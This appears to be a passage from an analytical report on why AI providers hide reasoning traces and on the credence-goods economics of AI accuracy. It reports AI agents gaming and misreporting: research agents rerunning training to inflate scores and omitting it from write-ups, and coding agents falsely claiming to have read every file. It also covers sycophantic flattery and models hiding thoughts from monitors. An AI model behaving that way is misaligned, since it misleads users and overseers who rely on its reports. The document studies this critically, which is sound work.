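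Users were often advised to ask a model to show its working before reasoning models existed, so a filter against copying is bound to catch some people who only want to check an answer. The tenant can presumably still ask why the notice period is 60 days, but the model would be explaining its answer after the fact. That explanation would be of little use to a competitor, and it may also tell the tenant little about how the model reached 60.

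Distillation is a real threat, but hiding reasoning traces protects only what a rival can't learn elsewhere. Anyone may train on R1's traces, so OpenAI or Anthropic gains from hiding its own only to the extent that they are better than R1's. Hiding traces also keeps them from developers who aren't competitors, such as one building tenancy software. Anthropic's 2025 offer of access to raw traces through its sales team shows that a provider can make exceptions for customers it has vetted.

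Some developers find it odd that companies guard reasoning traces so closely when research has found the traces unfaithful. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user asked why a company would then be "scared of people distilling against it". Another answered that a trace improves a model's performance even if it doesn't represent the model's real process. The maze experiments described earlier support this answer, since models there benefited from traces that made no sense as arguments.

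### Readability, speed and unsafe passages

OpenAI's claim that raw traces are hard to understand has experimental support. In a study by Bhambri and colleagues, participants rated R1's traces as far more frustrating than summaries of the same traces. This is a good reason to show the summary first, but not to refuse the raw trace to someone who asks for it, because a product could put it behind a button.

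Speed is a better argument for showing no thinking. When a developer leaves the thinking field empty, Anthropic's server doesn't have to send the thinking, so the answer starts to appear sooner. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, said in April 2026 that Claude Code hides the thinking for a similar reason, to avoid the time needed to write summaries. A user immediately asked whether he could see the actual thinking instead, without that delay. He had a point, since Anthropic needs the summariser only because it won't show the original.

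Traces can also contain things a company doesn't want to publish. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that the model's thinking might occasionally include harmful material on subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks. It encrypted only those passages and showed a notice in their place. Anthropic expected to do this rarely, which suggests that unsafe passages alone don't justify hiding everything.

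Its other security worry was harder to solve this way. Someone trying to get round a model's safeguards could read the thinking to learn why one attempt failed and how to improve the next. Any part of a trace might help, including parts that are harmless in themselves.

### Why a hidden trace can be more honest

OpenAI's most unusual reason for hiding reasoning traces is that hiding them may keep them accurate about the model's thinking. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to open a café on a street that already has three. The chatbot writes in its trace, "This looks weak, but she's excited. Be encouraging." It then praises the plan in its answer.

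If the user can read the trace, she learns that the praise is insincere, which is useful to her. She may also press the thumbs-down button or post a screenshot. A company that receives thousands of such complaints can try to stop the model from flattering users, which is difficult, or more easily train it to write politer traces. If it only makes the traces politer, the next one reads "A promising plan", the answer stays the same, and neither she nor the company can now see that the model is flattering her.

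OpenAI had this kind of problem in mind in 2024 when it hid its model's reasoning trace from users. It hoped to monitor traces for signs that a model was manipulating the user, and argued that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts "in unaltered form". OpenAI therefore couldn't train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users, and it didn't want users to read a trace without that training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) supported the argument against training the trace in this way, with the experiments on penalising bad thoughts described earlier.

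A provider can make a summary as tidy and polite as customers like without pushing the reasoning itself to look good, because a separate model writes the summary and, in Claude's case, the model that did the thinking never receives it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a similar division in which one model reasons, without being trained to sound nice, and another writes the answer people see.

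Anthropic raised a related but more speculative concern even as it made Claude's thinking visible. If a model learned during training that people would see its thoughts, it might think less predictably or deliberately hide some of them.

A trace stays candid because the provider doesn't train it. Hiding the trace makes that decision easier to keep, but it isn't necessary. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking without giving it the training that shapes Claude's character, and warned readers that the result might seem detached or half-baked. DeepSeek also showed R1's traces, but it rewarded the model during training for keeping to one language. DeepSeek reported that this made the traces easier to read but performance slightly worse.

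Hiding the trace doesn't guarantee that training won't affect it either. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see traces, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Hiding the trace also makes a provider's assurances about it harder for outsiders to check.

The benefit to the user is indirect. If a trace hidden from the tenant contains "I can't see the lease", she benefits only if the provider's monitoring catches the line and something then warns her or changes the answer. OpenAI's original argument also depended on the trace being faithful and legible. The hint tests cast doubt on the trace's faithfulness, and the decline in monitorability during 2026 weakens the argument further.

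Anthropic suggested a compromise in a footnote to its 2025 announcement. A company could train a model to be truthful when asked about its thinking, but not to reveal the thinking by default, and perhaps to refuse some requests for it. Claude's refusals now resemble the refusals in that suggestion. OpenAI's confessions are closer to the truthful answers, though OpenAI developed them as a training experiment, not as a replacement for the trace.

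### What developers use traces for

In the Hacker News discussion of Cherny's post, developers described how they use Claude's thinking. One wrote that reading it often revealed an instruction missing from the prompt. Another sometimes stopped Claude when it was thinking in the wrong direction, but more often he read the thinking after a failure, to work out how to word the request when he rolled the work back and tried again.

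A third developer had automated the reading by giving each of his unsupervised agents a small program that searched the agent's thinking for suspicious words. If Claude called a solution "pragmatic", the program interrupted it with an instruction to find the correct one. It did the same when Claude blamed a "pre-existing issue", which in his experience was never the real cause. A word search can't distinguish a real pre-existing issue from an excuse, however, and another developer objected that some of the problems in his own projects really had been there before Claude arrived.

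Traces can also show wasted effort. A commenter in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* complained that when reasoning is hidden, nobody can tell whether a model is stuck in a loop and wasting tokens. Gemini's hidden reasoning sometimes leaked into view, which was the only reason the commenter knew that it did this.

Nostalgebraist gave an example from work in March 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini could do almost all of a task but kept failing at one part that looked easy, and its reasoning was hidden. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible thinking showed that this part required a long series of written steps, and Claude succeeded only when it had enough room to write them all. OpenAI's reported reasoning-token counts suggested that o3-mini had been stopping too soon.

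Most of these uses don't require a strictly faithful trace. If a trace begins by misstating the task, the developer has learned something important, even if the rest doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. She is also unusually well placed to spot the mistake because she knows what she meant. The exam readers in Palod and colleagues' experiment had to check physics they couldn't do, whereas a developer can quickly compare "the user wants me to rewrite the tests" with her own intention. Fok and Weld recommended this kind of quick check.

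The main risk of interrupting a model because of its thinking is a false alarm. One developer in the discussion had often seen Claude write confused nonsense in its thinking and then do the right thing. Someone who interrupts at the first strange sentence will sometimes stop a model that was about to succeed. Another developer argued that the finished code is always better evidence of what Claude did than its thinking. That is true, but reviewing the code takes longer and happens after the work is done. None of these people had measured how often the thinking helped them catch a real mistake and how often it misled them.

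### Complaints and replies

Users objected strongly when Google replaced Gemini 2.5's raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, its site for developers. People who had used the thoughts to correct their prompts wrote on Google's forum that they now had to guess why the model had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product, replied that the value of raw thoughts was clear and that Google could explore bringing them back to the site. He added that few people read the thoughts in the consumer app. The change did let developers receive summaries automatically through the API, which they could not do before.

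The 2026 disputes over what Claude Code shows users began in February, when the tool stopped listing by default the names of the files it was reading. In the discussion of *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (2026), a Register story linked by beardyw, one developer said such details showed when Claude had misunderstood a request and started reading an entire codebase, or was about to change files it should have left alone. Cherny replied to critics that the team didn't want to hide everything, but might hide more as models became more capable and people trusted them more.

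For some purposes, a log of actions is better than a reasoning trace. It records which file Claude opened, so there is little doubt that it is faithful to what Claude did. But it can't show why Claude opened the file, and developers who want to correct a misunderstanding need to know that too.

Claude Code also stopped showing Claude's thinking in February. benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* analysed 6,852 sessions, with 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls. It linked the start of this change to a measurable drop in the quality of long, complex work, and estimated that thinking depth had fallen by about 67% by the end of February.

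Cherny answered that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not how Claude reasoned. The change also left the thinking out of the session files on users' computers, which he thought had probably distorted the analysis. He said two other changes did affect how much Claude thought. From 9 February the new Opus 4.6 set the length of its own thinking, and from 3 March its default effort was medium.

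The changes happened so close together that their timing can't show which of them harmed the work. Claude itself wrote the analysis, and most of the user's January logs, which would have provided the comparison, had been deleted. Still, the user had reason to suspect a problem with Claude Code. Anthropic later described a bug that spring that kept removing earlier thinking from a session, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its choices. Anthropic didn't catch the bug sooner partly because a separate change in how the tool displayed thinking had stopped it from appearing in most command-line sessions. It isn't clear that the bug affected the sessions in the analysis.

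The episode shows that hiding reasoning can also make it harder for customers to diagnose a problem. If they could have read Claude's thinking, they might have seen that it had become forgetful, or that it was thinking as much as before. Instead, they had to infer the cause from bad results, and Anthropic then had to persuade them that they were wrong.

Complaints continued with later models. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a forum post from June 2026, reported that developers could receive summaries of even the short remarks Claude Fable 5 wrote between tool calls. The post traced this to a page in Amazon's documentation and found no mention of it in Anthropic's. Anthropic now documents short progress updates between tool calls and is testing a setting that returns them as readable text while the main reasoning stays hidden.

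Some customers raised hidden reasoning with Anthropic in person. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on workshops in London, where developers worried about who was accountable for agents that worked for hours or days with little supervision. Some noted that new versions no longer displayed the reasoning. Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, called the system "incredibly secure". Security matters, but a secure agent can still misread its instructions.

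### How many people want faithful reasoning

Cherny said the thinking was hidden because "most people don't look at it". AI safety researchers had discussed the same possibility a year earlier, in March 2025, after OpenAI published its findings on penalising bad thoughts. James Chua, who researches whether reasoning traces are faithful, suggested that companies using AI might prefer true reasoning that sounds bad to false reasoning that sounds nice, because true reasoning makes problems easier to spot. Nostalgebraist agreed and told the story about o3-mini.

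Chua then had second thoughts. In *All of James Chua's Comments + Replies*, he seemed to worry that skilled users who debug with traces might be "only 1% of users", in which case the big companies wouldn't care. He asked whether researchers should try to teach more people about this practice, perhaps through people who post popular tips on using AI.

Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think shifting the market or consumers as a whole was very tractable. He saw more value in researchers talking to their friends at the companies and winning their support. He thought the first step had been to produce evidence like the evidence OpenAI had just published.

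Chua's 1% was a guess to illustrate his concern, and nobody in the exchange offered data. Later statements by the companies suggest the same but are no more precise. Weil said that power users, at least, wanted full traces, and neither Kilpatrick nor Cherny gave a figure for how many people read them.

Even an exact count of the people who read traces would be a poor measure of the traces' value. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source, but those who did rejected more wrong answers. A developer who reads traces counts as one reader, but she may also be responsible for software with thousands of users, all of whom benefit when she corrects a prompt.

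The complaints have the opposite weakness, because people who relied on the traces are the most likely to post about losing them, and developers who never opened them have no reason to. Hacker News users are also likely to be more technical than most people who build with AI, and some of them were arguing mainly about trust in Anthropic. The complaints do show that some people use traces in particular ways, and a detailed one can reveal a fault the company has missed, but we can't tell from them whether they represent Chua's 1% or half of all developers.

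An experiment could settle more than either kind of evidence. A provider could give randomly chosen developers the raw trace, a summary or neither, plant a misunderstanding in some of their tasks, and measure how quickly the developers found it. It could then test whether they would pay for the trace. Most of the studies described earlier tested people judging answers to set questions, not debugging their own software.

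Events since 2025 partly support Kokotajlo's advice. Complaints haven't brought raw traces back to Claude, GPT or Gemini, whereas internal safety concerns led to OpenAI's rule against penalising traces. The market has had some influence, though. OpenAI lengthened its summaries soon after DeepSeek showed a whole trace, which suggests that providers may respond faster to a competitor's product than to their own customers' complaints.

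### The price of writing more down

A company that wanted more informative traces could also choose a model that writes down more of its reasoning. OpenAI's December 2025 study of monitorability found that longer traces generally made it easier for a monitor to tell what a model was doing. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match the performance of a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but used more computation overall. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

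The computation needed to write an answer is roughly the amount per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a large model uses 10 units per token and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, for a total of 20,000 units. A smaller model uses 3 units per token but needs 10,000 tokens to reach the same answer, for a total of 30,000. By choosing the smaller model, the provider uses 50% more computation and gets a trace five times as long. The provider can't make this trade on a problem that the smaller model can't solve at any length.

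Longer traces may help automated monitors more than people. A program can search 10,000 tokens for signs of cheating, but someone who already finds raw traces frustrating is unlikely to want one five times as long. Young's hint tests also showed that longer traces are not necessarily more candid. A company might pay for the longer trace, monitor it automatically and show users a short summary.

Commercial pressure tends to favour less reasoning. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium in March 2026, Cherny described the setting as the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users. The tool displayed a notice of the change and let people opt out. One developer who missed the notice reported losing about a day of work to poorer results, and has since kept effort at the maximum.

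Cherny said that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers. They would get more thinking, but responses would take longer and use more tokens. They wouldn't see the thinking unless they changed the display setting.

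## What pays when buyers cannot check the answer

When a provider changes how long its model thinks, customers can see the new response time and bill, but may not notice whether the answers got better or worse. If customers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, a company gains little from being right. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in markets such as car repair and medical care, where the seller knows more than the buyer.

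### Search, experience and credence goods

Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, but they can judge an experience good, such as wine, only after they have tried it. The economist Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third kind, the credence good, whose quality buyers can't fully judge even after using it. Its typical example was repair work, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

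*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways the seller of a credence good can exploit the buyer. In undertreatment, the buyer needs an expensive service but gets a cheap one that doesn't solve the problem. In overtreatment, the buyer gets an expensive service when a cheap one would have been enough. In overcharging, the buyer gets the cheap service they need but pays for the expensive one.

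An AI service could fail its customers in the same three ways. It could guess the tenant's notice period instead of reading her lease, use thousands of reasoning tokens on a question that needed none, or bill her for tokens the model never generated.

Code that comes with tests is close to a search good, because a developer can run the tests before using the code, though they may miss a security hole that nobody discovers for years. A factual answer, such as a museum's opening hours, is a search good if the user checks the source before relying on it, but an experience good if the user learns it was wrong by finding the museum closed.

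Medical and strategic advice are closer to credence goods. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, and a patient who stays ill can't tell whether different advice would have helped. The owner of a failed café can't find out whether it would have survived on another street. A research report is slightly different, because a reader could in principle check every claim, but this might take as long as doing the research. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that some economists define credence goods this way, as goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase.

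The tenant's answer could be any of the three. She can check the 60-day figure by reading the lease, or find out it is wrong when the landlord objects. But if the lease requires only 30 days, she may pay an extra month's rent and never learn that she didn't owe it.

### When polish pays

A simple model shows how the chance of discovery affects what a provider earns. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a provider can make its answers more polished, for example by removing admissions of doubt. The polish adds appeal worth *g* per answer to the provider, but it also leads users to accept extra errors at a rate of *e* per answer. Users discover a share *q* of these errors, and each discovery costs the provider *L* in refunds, complaints and lost customers. Polish then pays when

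g > e × q × L

If *g* is 2 cents, *e* is 0.1 and *L* is $1, the expected cost of polish is 10 cents times *q*, so polish pays if users discover fewer than 20% of the extra errors.

| Task | Share of extra errors discovered (*q*) | Expected cost per answer | Provider's net gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | 0.80 | 8 cents | −6 cents |
| Factual query | 0.30 | 3 cents | −1 cent |
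| Medical or strategic advice | 0.10 | 1 cent | +1 cent |
| Research report | 0.05 | 0.5 cents | +1.5 cents |

The same company would therefore earn the most from a candid coding assistant and a medical assistant that gives polished advice. If it kept whichever version of each product earned more, it would end up with this pair without anyone deciding to mislead patients.

The harm to the user doesn't depend on *q* in the same way. If each accepted error costs her $3, polish costs her an average of 30 cents per answer, whether or not she discovers the errors. For medical advice, the provider gains 1 cent from polish that costs the user 30 cents.

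Most real displays probably cause fewer than 0.1 extra errors per answer. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so the explanation caused about 0.023 extra errors per answer. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it would cause about 0.005. At that rate, polish would be profitable even if users discovered every extra error, unless each discovery cost the provider more than about $4. A more accurate model therefore reduces both the harm polish does and the commercial penalty for it.

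Another assumption in the model is that polish has some appeal. This may no longer be true of flattery, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that users of one chatbot gained nothing from more flattery, and that many AI models on the market were less one-sided than that chatbot.

### What people bid for appeal and accuracy

Two recent experiments show roughly how much people would pay. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. Two of the versions had been preference-trained on ratings that these people and others gave two years earlier. Participants then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each version, up to $10.

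They bid $0.43 a week more for the version trained on their individual ratings than for the ordinary model, and $0.33 more for the version trained on everyone's pooled ratings. For someone who asks 20 questions a week, $0.43 is about 2 cents per answer, which happens to match the invented value of *g*.

The trained versions wrote longer replies and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. But they were more specific, and specificity predicted people's ratings about twice as strongly as sycophancy did, so part of the premium may reflect more useful answers. Ratings did not depend on whether a reply took a clear position or hedged, which is mildly encouraging for candid systems. The bids were hypothetical.

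In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The price was random, and anyone who had bid at least that much got to use the tool and paid that price rather than their bid, so people had no reason to bid less than the chance was worth to them.

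The average bid to use the tool was $0.27 after participants saw one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool had succeeded for them as often as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. People penalised errors only slightly, lowering their bids by 6 cents when the value would have fallen by 20. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so those who saw one error had good reason to expect less than 90% success.

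Participants could also see these errors easily, because they could compare each diagram with the sketch it was meant to match and then read a summary of the failures. With a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying it, a provider might only ever receive bids like the first group's.

Neither experiment measures how much people would pay for faithful reasoning. Kirk's participants bid for whole models, and Anthis's participants bid for a tool that showed no reasoning. The maze experiment described earlier comes closer because people gave up some of their earnings for a clearer route, but a clear route may not show how the AI found it.

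### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The people who mark the answers can recognise an error, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a benchmark can still reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

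Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer earns 0, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still have scored lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

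Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses on those and gets 10 right, so it scores 70 to the first model's 60, although it gave 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The expected score for an answer with a probability *p* of being right is then

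p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. In the example with 100 questions, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser now scores 70 − 90 = −20.

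The instructions have to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty. If the instructions give the penalty, a model can guess freely in a quiz and be more cautious on a question about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues want to build such penalties into the main benchmarks. They argue that separate tests for invented facts won't change much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

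Ordinary users mark answers more leniently than either scheme, because they give credit for errors they don't notice. Suppose a user gives one point for every answer she believes and deducts three for every error she notices. If she notices every error, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, as before. If she notices half, a wrong answer loses 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point on average, and the threshold falls to 50%. If she notices a quarter or fewer, wrong answers lose no points on average, so even a wild guess is worth making. A company that adopted the stricter benchmark could therefore lose customers to one that hadn't.

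One objection to the proposal is that users would leave a chatbot that often declined to answer. In Nahar and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people disliked individual refusals but generally thought no worse of a system that made a few. But participants had no rival chatbot to switch to, and a real product with a high threshold for answering might refuse far more often.

A model can also be candid without declining to answer. If it doesn't know someone's exact birthday, it could answer "sometime in autumn", as Kalai and colleagues suggest. The tenant's assistant could tell her that most leases require 30 or 60 days' notice and ask her to paste in the notice clause. She would probably like that better than a refusal.

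### Bills for hidden reasoning

Businesses that use a model through its API usually pay by the token, and they pay for reasoning tokens even when the provider hides them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google confirming this, and includes an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. If the visible answer had 300 tokens, the hidden reasoning would make up about 90% of the output charge. The customer sees the total but cannot check it against the reasoning text.

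*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls the possible abuse token inflation. A provider could overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model generated. It could also let the model generate extra tokens that don't improve the answer, which is closer to overtreatment. These papers show that a provider could do this, but they don't show that any provider has done it.

Researchers have proposed several audits. *CoIn* (2025) describes a trusted third party checking both the number of hidden tokens and whether they relate to the answer. In tests, this audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. Another, from the paper on predictive auditing, uses the question and the answer to estimate how much reasoning the model probably needed. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Token Inflation* that audits that rely on the provider's own evidence can't rule out overcharging.

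Even the token count of visible text is open to dispute, because software can often divide the same words into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives a provider a reason to report a division with more tokens. It proposes charging by the character instead, since anyone can count characters. This lets customers check the charge for a visible answer, but not for reasoning they never receive.

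Even an accurate token count would not rule out overtreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open by advising readers to ask a mechanic for the part he replaced. The old part proves that he replaced something, but only a driver who knows how to examine it can tell whether it was worn out. Similarly, a certified count of 2,624 tokens would prove that the model wrote them, but not that it needed them to answer the question. A developer who could read the trace might notice that the model had solved the problem in the first 400 tokens.

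The way buyers pay changes how a provider is tempted to exploit them. A provider that charges per token earns more when the model thinks longer, so a business paying this way should worry more about long answers. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra token costs the provider money, which gives it a reason to make the model think less, so subscribers should worry more about hasty answers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a similar effect in taxi fares, where the fixed part of the fare encourages drivers to serve many passengers instead of taking long routes.

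### Work that takes an expert to judge

Research reports had the lowest chance of discovery in the illustrative model, and recent tests suggest that the concern is realistic. The research group Epoch AI asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and that Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

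Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

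The write-ups also made the methods seem more original than they were. They explained in detail mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye point out that these descriptions weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked every sentence might have found nothing false and still believed that the models had invented something useful.

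In this case, the transcripts contained much of what the reports left out. A buyer who received only the report would have had to repeat the experiments to discover the problem. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes part of the reason for using it.

In a second experiment, the agents' poor work was hard to read rather than too smooth. Agents had six days and $3,000 in AI model calls to work on the central research question from one of two unpublished conference papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer found the prose so "dense and heavily hedged" that it often obscured what the agent had done.

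Hedging therefore doesn't guarantee candour. A tenant who reads "I couldn't open the lease" knows what to do next, but ten qualifications about how tenancy agreements vary could hide the same fact. The agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also consulted several automatic reviewers, gave the most weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. The paper describes most evaluations of AI research as limited to narrow tasks with verifiable results, which makes such problems easy to miss.

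Some overstatement is much easier to detect. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything.

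Runs with such claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent had opened every file, probably mostly because an agent can't find defects in files it hasn't opened. The false claim then adds to the harm by giving the user no reason to check those files herself.

Software can compare a report with a list of opened files, but even experts find it difficult to judge whether a research idea is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers first scored the proposals on their own, they agreed about which of two was better an estimated 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

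Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs, counting only judgments they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For these clearer cases, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which could be little better than guessing because the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

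Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures how often experts agree, not which ideas would have worked. It still suggests that a buyer can't easily check research advice by hiring one expert or asking another model. If two specialists agree on the better proposal barely more than half the time, a provider whose model writes weak but attractive proposals may get few clear complaints.

### What makes candour pay

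Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers of credence goods have a reason to be honest if customers are alike, the same seller does both the diagnosis and the repair, and customers are protected by either verifiability or liability. Verifiability means that customers can confirm which service they received, and liability means that the seller must provide a service good enough to solve the problem. With verifiability, for example, a garage can set its prices so that it earns the same profit on a small repair as on a large one, and it then gains nothing by recommending the wrong one.

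Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 people who played buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a basic or a superior service but didn't know which. The seller found out after the buyer agreed to trade, then chose which service to provide and which price to charge. The buyer earned a fixed sum if the service was good enough and nothing if it wasn't. The researchers compared markets with and without liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before).

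Liability made a large difference. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, although theory had predicted it would be enough. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided a service too poor to help.

The result for competition points to a risk in AI markets, where buyers can compare prices and response times in minutes but may need months to compare accuracy. A provider that shortens its model's reasoning to cut its price will win customers at once, and may lose few of them later if they don't notice the extra mistakes.

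Liability also mattered most when language models took both roles. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), the selling models always cheated unless the researchers had explicitly given them some concern for others. The buying models stayed out of the market unless buying was clearly their best option. In single encounters, only liability solved the problem. Without any protection, human markets did much better than AI markets, but they did worse under liability. A company that sends an AI agent to buy services from other agents may therefore depend on liability more than a person would.

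Both experiments made liability perfect, because the rules prevented sellers from providing too little. Outside the laboratory, the tenant would first have to discover that the 60-day figure was wrong, then show that the answer had caused her loss. Liability raises *L*, the cost of each discovered error, but has no effect on errors that nobody discovers. Liability would work better if the provider also had to keep the trace or a log of the agent's actions, which could show that the PDF reader had failed.

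Reputation may matter more for AI than it did in the experiment. Buyers in the experiment knew only how a seller had treated them, whereas users of the same model can tell each other what they find, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Reputation also works better for experience goods, whose quality buyers learn through use. Dulleck and colleagues cite experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which reputation improved the quality of such goods and competition improved it further. Candour should therefore be profitable sooner on factual queries, where users often find out that an answer was wrong, than on strategic advice.

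Repeat purchases help for a similar reason. With the illustrative figures for research reports, a user discovers an extra error in only 0.5% of answers, but over 1,000 answers the chance that she discovers at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. She may then become suspicious of the answers she can't check. A developer who catches an assistant inventing a test result might well stop asking it for medical advice, so honesty about code could protect a provider's other business. This depends on the user treating one discovery as evidence about the whole product.

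Buyers with expert knowledge are harder to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Professional buyers of AI can also run trials on their own work. Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They found the trials more work than running a standard benchmark, and few individual users could do anything similar. Those users may still benefit if the provider improves the model for its business customers and sells the same model to everyone.

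Outside testers can do some of this checking for the public, but their scores depend on how they run the tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on a set of science questions, depending on the settings. On a programming benchmark, changing the software that connects a model to its tools moved the score by up to 15 percentage points. A buyer who chooses a model for its three-point lead may be responding to the test set-up. Large differences are more informative, as are tests for the specific failure the buyer is worried about, such as an agent claiming to have read files it never opened.

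Providers can also make errors easier to discover by returning tests with code, quoting the clause beside a notice period, or listing the files an agent opened. In the illustrative model, this raises *q* and makes polish less profitable. A provider whose answers are more accurate than its rivals' has a good reason to do this, because customers can then see the accuracy they are paying for. A buyer might therefore be wary of a provider that offers no such evidence. But a missing reasoning trace is only weak grounds for suspicion, since even a provider with excellent answers may hide its traces to keep competitors from copying them.
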